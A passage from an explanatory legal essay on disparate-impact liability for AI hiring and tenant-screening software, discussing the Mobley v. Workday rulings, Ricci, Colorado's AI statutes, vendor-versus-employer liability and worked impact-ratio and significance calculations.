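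The Office's strongest support is *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision on the Voting Rights Act. Congress had amended section 2 of that Act to forbid certain discriminatory results, and courts had applied the amendment broadly for decades. The Supreme Court held that section 2 imposes liability only where the circumstances create "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". The Office proposes to treat Title VII the same way. It expresses no view on disparate impact in age claims under the ADEA, because age, unlike race, is not a suspect ground under the Constitution.

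### The statute and the precedents on the other side

The opinion is hard to reconcile with the text Congress enacted in 1991, which requires the employer to prove business necessity. Presuming that tests are job-related puts the burden back on the applicant, where *Wards Cove* had left it until Congress deliberately moved it. Congress also denied damages to people who prove only disparate impact, so it evidently saw disparate impact and intentional discrimination as different wrongs. The Office could reply that Congress chose a weaker remedy because the proof of intent is weaker. That is possible, but the Act does not mention intent as an element of a disparate-impact claim.

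The Act is a particular problem for the Office's position on alternative practices. Congress specified that the law on alternatives should be as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*, but the Office cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must be equally effective once cost is counted. The Office has a partial answer, because the passage it cites repeats an opinion from 1988, before the cut-off. However, only four justices, not a majority, joined that part of the 1988 opinion.

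*Griggs* poses another problem for the Office, which lists diplomas and aptitude tests as presumptively job-related. Duke Power lost over those same requirements, without any finding of discriminatory intent. The Office responds that the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests still suggested a serious risk of intent. That is a fair reading of the history, but the Supreme Court based its decision on the lack of any proven connection between the requirements and the work. Lower courts have to follow *Griggs* as the Court decided it.

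Former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which is language about effects. They also object that the Office cites no evidence that employers respond to the doctrine by choosing people by race. The constitutional argument depends on the doctrine pushing employers to do so. But an employer can lawfully protect itself by validating its test or replacing it with a better one, without preferring anyone by race. If most employers do that, the case for reading the statute narrowly is much weaker. The Office relies on the cost of validation to show that they will not, but a long list of documents is weak evidence of how firms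 behave.

Burrows (2026) has since made the same case specifically for hiring software in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, where her test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. She led the EEOC when it began applying existing law to these systems, so she is defending her own policy, but her test is essentially the one the Court applied to Duke Power.

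### What *Ricci v. DeStefano* decided

Both sides claim support from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, used written and oral exams to choose firefighters for promotion. On the lieutenant's exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed and 6 of 19 Black candidates did. No Black candidate scored high enough on that exam or the captain's exam for immediate promotion. The city feared a disparate-impact suit if it used the results, so it threw them out. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued for disparate treatment.

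The firefighters won five to four. The Court held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" to believe that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. The city had no such basis, because the exams were job-related and it could not point to an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact that it had refused to adopt.

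The Office takes *Ricci* as proof that the doctrine pushes employers toward decisions based on race, and it relies heavily on a separate opinion by Justice Scalia, which no other justice joined. Scalia suggested that disparate impact might survive as a tool to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, and warned that the Court would eventually have to decide whether the doctrine is constitutional. The former officials emphasise that the majority kept both prohibitions in force and set a rule for cases where they conflict.

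The narrower reading of *Ricci* is better. The decision restricts what an employer may do after people have taken a test and come to rely on the results. The majority said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity, whatever their race. If the logistics company tries out its program before buying it, finds that women do badly, and learns that the program deducts points for employment gaps that have no bearing on the job, *Ricci* gives it room to choose a different program. The company would face much more legal risk if it scored a year's applicants and then cancelled the list because it disliked the totals. It may not add points to women's scores either, because the 1991 Act forbids adjusting test scores by sex or race.

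But the *Ricci* majority expressly declined to decide whether a legitimate fear of disparate-impact liability can ever justify discriminatory treatment under the Constitution. After *Callais*, it is unsafe to assume that the present Court will preserve the disparate-impact doctrine in full. The former officials distinguish *Callais* because it concerned a congressional map that a state had deliberately drawn by race, which is unlike an employer replacing a bad test. That distinction is sound as far as it goes, but it would weaken if the Court decided that changing a neutral rule to alter racial results is itself racial discrimination.

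### The Montgomery County case

The Supreme Court may address that point in *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, which it agreed to hear on 19 October 2026. The plaintiffs are challenging admissions rules at selective public magnet schools in Maryland. The rules do not mention race, but the plaintiffs say the school board adopted them to reduce the proportion of Asian students. The question is whether they must also prove that Asian students as a group suffered "an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool".

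Those words can mislead, because the case concerns intentional discrimination under the Constitution. Unequal effect matters there only because a plaintiff may have to prove it in addition to a discriminatory purpose. Suppose 250 of 1,000 applicants are Asian, and Asian applicants win 27 of 100 places under the new rules, down from 40 under the old ones. In the lower court's view, they have no claim even if they can prove that the board wanted fewer Asian students, because 27% of the places is more than their 25% share of the applicants. The plaintiffs would instead compare the new result with the old one, which shows a loss of 13 places.

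The lower court's rule comes from a similar case about a selective school in Virginia, *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, which the Supreme Court declined to hear in 2024. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, argues that the rule would permit all kinds of deliberate discrimination. Somin's wife was one of the plaintiffs' lawyers in the Virginia case. The objection is still serious, because the rule would let a public body deliberately cut a group's places as long as the group kept its proportional share.

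A ruling for the Montgomery County plaintiffs could make it riskier to fix a biased system. If intent to change the racial mix is enough to prove discrimination, even when the group that loses places still does better than its share, people who did better under the old system could sue a public body that dropped an input to help Black applicants. Courts might well extend this reasoning to disparate-treatment claims against private employers under Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel already applies it to neutral changes that an employer makes to alter its racial balance. Firms would then have good reason to record why they changed a model and to show that the input they removed predicted nothing about the job.

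The ruling cannot by itself abolish disparate-impact claims. The Court has not agreed to consider whether the 1991 Act or the Fair Housing Act is constitutional, and the three steps in Title VII will be the same whichever side wins. A broad opinion could still give defendants new arguments against those statutes. The Court normally decides a case accepted in October by early the following July, and until then lower courts must apply the existing precedents.

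### Private suits and state enforcement

Private plaintiffs continue to bring disparate-impact claims, including one against Workday that is proceeding in California. A company that relies on the federal retreat also risks being sued years later. ECOA gives an applicant five years to sue, so a loan refused in December 2026 can lead to a lawsuit until December 2031, almost three years into the next presidential term. Title VII's deadlines are much shorter, but an employer that keeps using a program can face a new claim each time it uses the results to reject people. The Supreme Court held this in *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), a case about a firefighters' exam.

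Fourteen state attorneys general also issued guidance on 17 September 2026 affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). California's and Illinois's rules on hiring software do not depend on the EEOC's priorities. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, targets systems that a firm develops or deploys with intent to discriminate, and disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent under the act. Because state laws differ, an employer that uses one program across the country has to meet the rules of the strictest state where it hires.

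A change in federal policy would not override state laws, but a Supreme Court ruling could. If the Court only read Title VII narrowly, California could keep a broader rule. If it held that liability for unequal effects unconstitutionally pressures employers to make decisions based on race, the same reasoning would threaten state laws, because the Fourteenth Amendment binds the states. As of December 2026, no court has to accept that argument.

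| Law | Will federal agencies bring a claim about effects? | Can a private person bring one? | What can states do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (race, sex, religion and national origin in employment) | Unlikely. The 2025 order gives these claims low priority, and the June 2026 opinion would defeat most of them | Yes, after a charge to the EEOC | Enforce their own employment laws, including those on hiring software in California and Illinois |
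| ADEA (age in employment) | Unlikely under the 2025 order. The June 2026 opinion does not address age | Employees can. For job applicants it depends on the federal court | Enforce their own age discrimination laws |
| Americans with Disabilities Act, Title I (disability in employment) | Unlikely under the 2025 order, though agencies can still pursue a refusal to accommodate | Yes, and one applicant can sue without group statistics | Enforce their own disability laws |
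| Fair Housing Act | Unlikely. HUD has proposed deleting its own test | Yes, within two years, under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision | Enforce their own housing laws, some of which protect more groups |
| ECOA (credit) | No. The CFPB denies that the claim exists | Uncertain. A borrower can sue within five years, but a court must first reject the CFPB's reading | Enforce state credit laws that protect borrowers better |
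| Title VI (programmes with federal funding) | Not under the Justice Department's own rules, since December 2025 | No, only for intentional discrimination | Act only where a state law covers the funded body |

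## Deciding whether the software firm or its customer is liable

The woman rejected by the logistics company's program can sue the company no matter who wrote the program. Under Title VII an employer is responsible for a hiring practice that it "uses", with no exception for practices it bought. She may also want to sue the software firm. If the firm has sold the same program to four hundred employers, one judgment against it could change hiring at all of them. But Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, and the software firm never considered employing her.

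*Mobley v. Workday* is the most advanced attempt to overcome that difficulty. Nearly four years after Derek Mobley filed it, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The rulings so far have addressed only who may sue, under which law and with what evidence.

### Mobley's hundred rejections

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out Mobley's allegations, which Judge Rita Lin had to accept as true at that stage. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He would find a job on a site such as LinkedIn, follow the link to a Workday page on the employer's website, and upload a résumé showing that he graduated in 1995. Many employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or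 personality test, and he alleges that people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse on these tests.

One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where Mobley was already working as a contractor, and its requirements matched the work he was doing. The company rejected him the next month. He applied for another job, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m. Mobley argues that nobody reads applications at that hour.

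Judge Lin compared the plaintiff's record to a hundred qualified applicants like him all failing at one employer, and held that it made a disparate impact plausible. The record would be weak proof of one, however. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and more than 27 million offers in 2024, or about one offer for every thirteen applications. Someone with average odds would be rejected a hundred times in a row in about one of 2,700 cases. But odds vary a great deal between applicants, and for someone with a 3% chance each time, it would happen in about one of 21 cases. The rejections justify investigating the software, but only data on many applicants could show how it affected them.

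### An agent but not an employment agency

Mobley first argued that Workday is an employment agency, which the statutes define as someone who regularly undertakes to "procure" employees for an employer. Judge Lin interpreted "procure" to mean finding employees. Because Mobley had found the jobs himself and dealt with Workday only after deciding to apply, she dismissed the claim without permission to amend it.

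Mobley's argument that Workday is an agent succeeded. Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA all cover "any agent" of an employer. Federal appeals courts in other regions had held that a third party can itself be liable when an employer delegates a traditional employer function to it. In *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association* (1982), for example, an outside administrator calculated pensions from mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women. The court held the administrator liable because the employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to it. Choosing whom to interview is a more traditional employment function than calculating pensions, and Judge Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating it to software from delegating it to people. The EEOC supported Mobley in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024),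 filed before the agency retreated from such cases.

Workday replied that Congress mentioned agents only to make employers liable for what their agents do. It cited *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to hold individual supervisors liable as agents. Judge Lin ruled that Workday had raised the argument too late and that it failed anyway, because the appeals court had been concerned about people with limited resources whom their employers could easily discipline. Workday is neither short of resources nor closely controlled by its customers.

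She also asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a software firm knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and that the employers who buy it don't know it does this. The lawyer agreed that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. If the software firm could not be sued either, nobody would be liable for deliberate racial discrimination.

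That is a powerful argument for letting applicants sue vendors over intentional discrimination. It is much weaker for the claims that Mobley has left, because an employer is liable for disparate impact without knowing anything about how its software works. Here the agent theory adds a second defendant to a claim that already had one. (Judge Lin dismissed the claims that Workday discriminated on purpose, since awareness of unequal effects does not amount to intent, but Mobley may ask to restore them if evidence of intent turns up.)

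Control is another weak point. In ordinary agency law, an agent acts for someone else and under that person's control, yet Judge Lin used the customers' lack of tight control over Workday to explain why *Miller* did not apply. An appeals court that gave "agent" its ordinary meaning could conclude that Workday is too independent to be one. The counterargument is that agent status in the older cases depends on the function the employer delegated, and a firm that does the initial screening for four hundred employers performs that function no matter who supervises it. I expect this argument to persuade many judges, but a trial judge's ruling binds no other court.

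### Who counts as "denied a recommendation"

In May 2025 the age claim became a collective action, in which people join by opting in. Judge Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) approved notice to all people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Workday objected that the group had no members, because it recommends nobody, and that the group was too large, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Judge Lin answered that widespread discrimination, if it happened, would not justify withholding notice.

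Under Judge Lin's definition of the phrase, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application and produced a result other than a recommendation to hire. Workday must also have passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares a résumé with the job posting and reports the match as strong, good, fair or low. An applicant graded "low" could qualify even if a recruiter made the final decision. She left the parties to work out whether "fair" or "good" counts as a denial.

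The group excludes people whom Workday's software screened only on criteria that the employer alone had chosen. Members did not have to show that they were qualified, because the injury, on this theory, is having to compete on unequal terms. An applicant's qualifications may matter later if she wants damages.

### The 2026 rulings

Workday next challenged the age claim itself, arguing in March 2026 that Congress had considered amending the ADEA to cover applicants and had failed to do so. Judge Lin wrote that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments, HR Dive reports. Workday also cited a 2024 decision that ended the courts' duty to defer to agencies' readings of statutes. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* notes that judges may still agree with an agency when they find its reading right. The ruling lets the collective continue, but it conflicts with appeals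 court decisions in Atlanta and Chicago. The Ninth Circuit has yet to answer the question in this case, and the claims of everyone who has joined depend on it. Workday asked for permission to appeal the question to that court immediately. Judge Lin refused in early July because an early appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

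The June ruling on California law may prove more important to other vendors. In March Judge Lin had dismissed the California claims because the plaintiffs had shown no connection to the state. They then alleged that Workday designs, maintains and runs the tools from its California headquarters, and she let the claims proceed. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she held that Workday's liability does not depend on its customers' liability. She relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that a firm that carries out regulated activities for an employer can be directly liable for its own conduct. An applicant in Ohio may therefore have a claim under California law against a California vendor, even if she has no such claim against the Ohio employer.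 California's 2025 regulations also support holding vendors liable, since they define an agent to include someone who screens applicants for an employer through an automated system.

Judge Lin also restored a disability claim by a plaintiff who has had cancer and has asthma. In March the complaint had not explained how software could detect either condition, but the new version alleged that the software could infer them from medical leave and from patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. The plaintiffs had also added a theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the tools on its own applicants. She struck it out, but only because they had added it without permission.

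### The missing evidence

The plaintiffs have had more trouble getting data than getting past motions to dismiss. They asked for the results of Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, but a magistrate judge refused the request in May 2026 because Workday's lawyers had curated the test data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because Workday has no legal right to obtain them on demand. Some of the employers that the plaintiffs approached for data had told them to ask Workday.

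The records are stored on Workday's servers, so the plaintiffs tried again, arguing that Workday possesses them. They lost in July. According to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026), the court found that the records are in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to enter freely. Strydom concludes that an employer that wants to show its screening is fair will need its own evidence, because a vendor may keep its bias tests privileged.

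In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. In its reply of 10 November, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. It says two companies built the three disputed features, each customer switches them on and configures them, and recruiters decide whom to reject. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it.

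Workday's best argument is that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The feature cannot have caused the rejections at employers that had not enabled it. But most applications end in rejection or silence, so a proper test would compare how often older and younger applicants got through at employers with the feature on and at employers with it off. That requires records that the plaintiffs have been unable to get from Workday. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

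### Which products fall inside the theory

Whether a vendor is an agent depends on what its product does for the customer. Judge Lin reasoned that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove every applicant over forty and sends the rejections by email, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider is an agent, because neither took part in the decision. Other products fall between the spreadsheet and the tools that Mobley describes.

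| Product | Who supplies the standard | Is the vendor likely to be an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that removes anyone without a licence the employer has specified | Employer | No |
| Model that grades each applicant's fit for a recruiter to read | Vendor | Yes, on the reasoning in *Mobley*, even though a person decides |
| Model that scores applicants and rejects those below a cut-off the employer picks | Vendor for the score, employer for the cut-off | Probably |
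| Model that learns from the employer's own past hires | Employer's past choices, through the vendor's method | Unsettled |
| Tool that suggests past applicants for new jobs | Vendor | Probably, and it may be an employment agency too |

The program the logistics company bought is of the third kind. The company chose to advance the top fifth, but the software firm's score determined who was in it.

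Liability is harder to assign when a model learns from past hires. The vendor will argue that it only carries out the customer's preferences, and an applicant will reply that the customer never chose to prefer, say, people without career breaks. Judge Lin left it to later evidence to show how much employers' preferences drive any disparity. Workday's Fetch feature raises a different problem. Mobley lost on the employment agency theory because he had not alleged that Workday finds candidates, but Fetch does this by bringing up past applicants for recruiters.

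Liability is even harder to assign for general-purpose chatbots. Suppose a recruiter pastes two hundred résumés into one and asks for the best ten. The chatbot plays a larger part in the selection than Candidate Skills Match does, so a test based on function would cover its developer. But the recruiter has not delegated anything to the developer in the ordinary sense, and the developer may not know that the chatbot is being used for hiring. A court would probably consider whether the developer marketed the product for recruitment.

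This distinction gives vendors a reason to leave more choices to the customer. A firm that lets each employer set the weights can argue that its product is more like a spreadsheet. The employer then carries more of the liability, perhaps without understanding the weights any better.

### Tenant screening: SafeRent and CoreLogic

Housing law makes it easier for an applicant to begin a claim, because the Fair Housing Act forbids anyone, not just landlords, from making a home "unavailable" on a protected ground. Two tenant-screening cases nevertheless had different outcomes.

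Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021. SafeRent, a screening firm, scored her 324, below the 443 the landlord required. She and others sued, alleging that the score harmed Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and did not account for vouchers. SafeRent argued that landlords make the decisions. In July 2023 the judge refused to dismiss the housing claims against the firm, which later settled for about $2.3 million without admitting liability. It also agreed to stop issuing scores for voucher holders for five years unless an independent body had validated them.

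In the CoreLogic case, Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son Mikhail to move from a nursing home into her flat in Connecticut. The landlord refused after CoreLogic's software reported a disqualifying criminal record. The record was an old shoplifting charge that had never led to a conviction. After a trial, the judge held in July 2023 that CoreLogic was not liable under the Fair Housing Act. The landlord had chosen which kinds of record would count and could have looked into Mikhail's case itself. The plaintiffs appealed, so a screening firm should check the outcome before relying on the ruling.

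The products explain much of the difference. SafeRent built a score from inputs that it selected and weighted, whereas CoreLogic matched records against categories that the landlord had picked, which is close to the spreadsheet. But the CoreLogic judge ruled after hearing the evidence, while the SafeRent judge had only allegations. SafeRent's settlement sets no precedent, and the company might have won at trial by showing that landlords treated its score as one factor among several.

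### Treating the score as a credit report

The judge ruled against CoreLogic on one point, finding that it had broken the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 by failing to give Arroyo her son's file when she asked for it. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, two job applicants are trying to apply the same statute to hiring software. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants, scores their likely fit for a job from zero to five, and sends the scores to employers without ever showing them to the applicants.

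The statute covers firms that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports on them to others, and it expressly includes reports used for employment. Such a firm must let people see their files and dispute errors, and an employer must give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it. If Eightfold's scores are reports of this kind, the applicants need not prove discrimination, and it does not matter whether Eightfold acted as the employer's agent. For wilful violations the statute allows $100 to $1,000 a person without proof of financial loss, so a class of 10,000 could recover between $1 million and $10 million.

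Eightfold denies drawing on social media and says it works with data that applicants and employers provide. That matters because a firm that only processes an employer's own files on the employer's behalf looks more like a software supplier than an agency compiling dossiers. In 2024 the CFPB advised that the Act could cover algorithmic scores of workers, but it withdrew the guidance in 2025. The theory is also limited because an applicant who sees her score and corrects an error in it may still face a model that gives women lower scores.

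### What a contract can shift, and Colorado's two laws

A software contract usually states who pays if someone sues. An *indemnity* clause obliges one party to cover the other's losses. The clause does not stop an applicant from suing whichever firm the law makes liable, but it affects who ultimately pays.

Without an indemnity clause in the contract, the logistics company might bear the whole cost of a biased score. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer that has paid for a Title VII violation has no right to make another wrongdoer contribute. Even with a clause, a court may refuse to enforce it. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), an appeals court refused to let a property owner recover from its architect for buildings that broke federal accessibility rules, because an owner that could pass on the whole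 cost would have less reason to comply. Another appeals court was more lenient in 2017, when Los Angeles sought to recover from contractors over inaccessible buses and bus facilities. Software contracts raise the same conflict, and a vendor may in any case have capped its liability at a year's fees.

Colorado has tried to settle some of this by statute. Its 2024 law, the first broad American act on discrimination by AI systems, required both developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed its effective date from February to June 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it, arguing that it violated freedom of speech, and the Justice Department joined the challenge on equal protection grounds. The legislature repealed the act in May, before it took effect, and replaced it with Senate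 Bill 26-189.

The replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the general duty of care and concentrates on disclosure. It covers software that materially influences decisions about employment, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care and essential government services. Developers must give deployers documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must tell people that they are using such software and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain what part it played. The person can have wrong data corrected and ask for a human review. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, and must usually give a firm a chance to correct a violation first.

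A rejected applicant therefore cannot sue over a missing notice, but she can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law. Under the act, courts are to divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. Suppose she wins $100,000, and the court finds the software firm 70% at fault for training on biased labels and the logistics company 30% at fault for ignoring a warning in the documentation. The software firm pays $70,000 and the logistics company pays $30,000. The act also voids clauses that would make one of them pay for the other's own discrimination, so the software firm could not use its standard terms to pass its $70,000 share to the customer. This is a sensible rule where the vendor writes the contract and the customer cannot inspect the model. But dividing fault requires evidence about the training data and the customer's settings, and the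 Workday plaintiffs have spent much of 2026 failing to get such evidence.

### A detector, a driving system and a fleet

For both hiring software and driverless taxis, it helps to ask who set the criterion, who could have changed it, who saw the results, and what liability the contract shifted. If one company builds the system and runs the taxis, these questions all concern that company. They may concern several companies if, for example, one firm supplied the pedestrian detector in the taxi that hit the nine-year-old girl, a second built the driving software around it, and a third ran the fleet.

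The supplier and the developer both contributed to the criterion, here the confidence score that a detection must reach before the vehicle acts on it. Suppose the developer set that threshold at 0.5, and in the first images the girl scored 0.45 where an adult would have scored 0.6. The supplier's training caused the difference in scores, and the developer's threshold meant that this difference delayed the vehicle's response by half a second. A threshold of 0.4 would have let the vehicle respond to her sooner, but it would also have made the vehicle brake more often for postboxes.

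The supplier could have trained on more images of children, and the developer could have lowered the threshold at dusk. The fleet operator could do neither, but it could have kept its taxis off certain streets at certain hours or run them more slowly. A taxi covers about 4.2 metres in half a second at 30 kilometres an hour, and about 5.6 metres at 40. An operator that knew about the detection gap and still ran its taxis at 40 would find it hard to put all the blame on the detector.

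Whether a firm knew of a gap in performance depends on which results it saw. The supplier may have separate miss rates for adults and children, if it measured them. The developer may have received only a single average. The operator has road records of hard braking and near misses, which the other two cannot see unless the contract gives them access. If nobody combines the test results with the road records, a gap that affects children can persist without any of the three firms noticing.

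The contract will divide the cost among the firms. Colorado's rule against indemnities will not prevent this, because it does not cover driving decisions. The contract does not limit the girl's claims, because she did not sign it. The agent theory does not help her either, since it makes an agent share liability that a statute places on someone else, and no employment, housing or credit statute imposes liability here. She will more likely sue over a defective product, for which a manufacturer can be liable without fault. If a jury awards her $8 million against the developer and the supplier's indemnity is capped at $2 million, the developer must pay the other $6 million itself.

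## Working through a disparate-impact claim with numbers

The logistics company also uses its screening program to hire dispatchers, who plan routes and direct drivers. For this job a recruiter reads every application that scores 60 or more. Over a year 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the program passes 300 of the men and 210 of the women. One of the rejected women, who scored 55, sues under Title VII. Her claim involves three steps, which concern disparate impact, business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives.

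### How large the gap is

The *impact ratio* is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the rate of the most favoured group. If 30% of men and 21% of women pass, the women's impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70.

The usual benchmark is the *four-fifths rule* in the Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC (1978) adopted with other federal agencies. Those agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for a disparity that the employer has to justify. The women would need 240 passes to reach 0.80, 30 more than they got.

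The ratio does not reflect how many people applied. If a small firm's program passes three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but passing one more woman would raise it to 1. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* therefore treats four-fifths as a rule of thumb that helps the agencies find serious discrepancies, not as a legal definition of discrimination.

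Courts often give more weight to a significance test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. For two pass rates the usual calculation is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the pass rate for everyone together. Here p is 510 out of 2,000, or 0.255. The bottom of the fraction comes to 0.0195, and the gap of 0.09 is 4.6 times that. If men and women had the same chance of passing, a gap this wide in either direction would turn up about four times in a million. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) the Supreme Court indicated that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a doubtful explanation, and many courts draw the line near z = 2.

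If only 100 men and 100 women apply and the program passes 30 men and 21 women, the ratio is still 0.70, but z falls to 1.5, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. With very large numbers of applicants, the reverse can happen, and z can be high even when the ratio is close to 1.

| Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Statistically significant? |
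|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 | 0.70 | 4.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 30 of 100 | 21 of 100 | 0.70 | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,700 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 4.7 | No | Yes |

In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court had to choose between the impact ratio and statistical significance as the measure of disparate impact. The Boston police tested officers' hair for drugs, and over eight years about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine, against just under 0.3% of white ones. The city pointed out that the pass rates, 98.7% and 99.7%, give an impact ratio of 0.99. The court still found a disparate impact because the gap was statistically significant. That seems right, since Black officers were more than four times as likely to fail. When nearly everyone passes, dividing one pass rate by the other hides large differences in failure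 rates.

The Guidelines allow for both measures. A gap smaller than one-fifth can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. A claimant with few applicants to compare can add results from a longer period, or from other employers that used the same procedure in the same way. The second option is more promising with software than it was with paper tests, because the firm that sold the logistics company its program has four hundred other customers. But the claimant would need records from those customers, and the plaintiffs suing Workday have struggled to get similar records.

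Before the EEOC retreated from disparate-impact claims, its *Title VII and AI* (2023) applied these principles to hiring software. It suggested that an employer ask its vendor whether the vendor had tested a tool only against the four-fifths rule or also for statistical significance. The agency took the document off its website in January 2025, but the question is still worth asking because a court may rely on the significance test. Engineers can use the same two measures to compare a pedestrian detector's results for adults and children.

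### Which applicants to count

The company's lawyers will probably argue that the 2,000 applicants are the wrong people to compare. Suppose the company ran a campaign that year to attract women with no transport experience, and 300 of the 1,000 women applied because of it. The program passed 21 of those 300 and 189 of the other 700. Without the campaign's applicants, the women's pass rate is 27%, the impact ratio is 0.90 and z is about 1.3. Under the Guidelines, which support this argument, a large difference may not count as adverse impact if special recruiting has made the pool of female candidates atypical. Without such a rule, an employer could expose itself to a claim by trying to attract more women.

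The Guidelines also cover the opposite problem, where an employer's conduct has discouraged women from applying. The women who still apply may be unusually well qualified, which would make their pass rate look better than it should. *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) concerned height and weight minimums for prison guards in Alabama. The Supreme Court accepted national figures on men's and women's height and weight, partly because people who knew they were too short might not have applied.

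A harder dispute concerns qualifications. Suppose the job requires a commercial driving licence, which 600 of the men and 420 of the women hold, and everyone who passed has one. Among licence holders, the program passed 300 of 600 men and 210 of 420 women, which is half of each group. The score then shows no disparity, and the claim against the scoring model fails. But the licence requirement has an impact ratio of 0.70, so the applicant can challenge that instead. The company would then have to explain why a desk job requires a commercial driving licence.

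### Which practice caused it

This is why Title VII makes the applicant connect the disparity to a particular practice. In the rest of the example nobody needs a licence, and the practice is the program's score together with the cut-off of 60. The company may insist that she identify the input responsible, since the U.S. Code requires her to show that "each particular challenged employment practice" causes a disparity. She can answer that the score's elements cannot be separated, which would make the whole score one practice under the statute. She can also cite the official legislative history of the 1991 Act, which allows courts to analyse components of a single test together and gives the height and weight rules in *Dothard* as the example. A score that merges two hundred inputs into one number fits that description better than height and weight did.

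The company cannot avoid the claim by hiring more women later in the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white candidates. The Supreme Court held that this balanced "bottom line" was no defence, because Title VII protects each person whom the test excluded. Under the Guidelines, the enforcement agencies usually do not examine the parts of a process whose total result is balanced, but this policy covers only the cases the government brings and does not prevent an applicant from suing.

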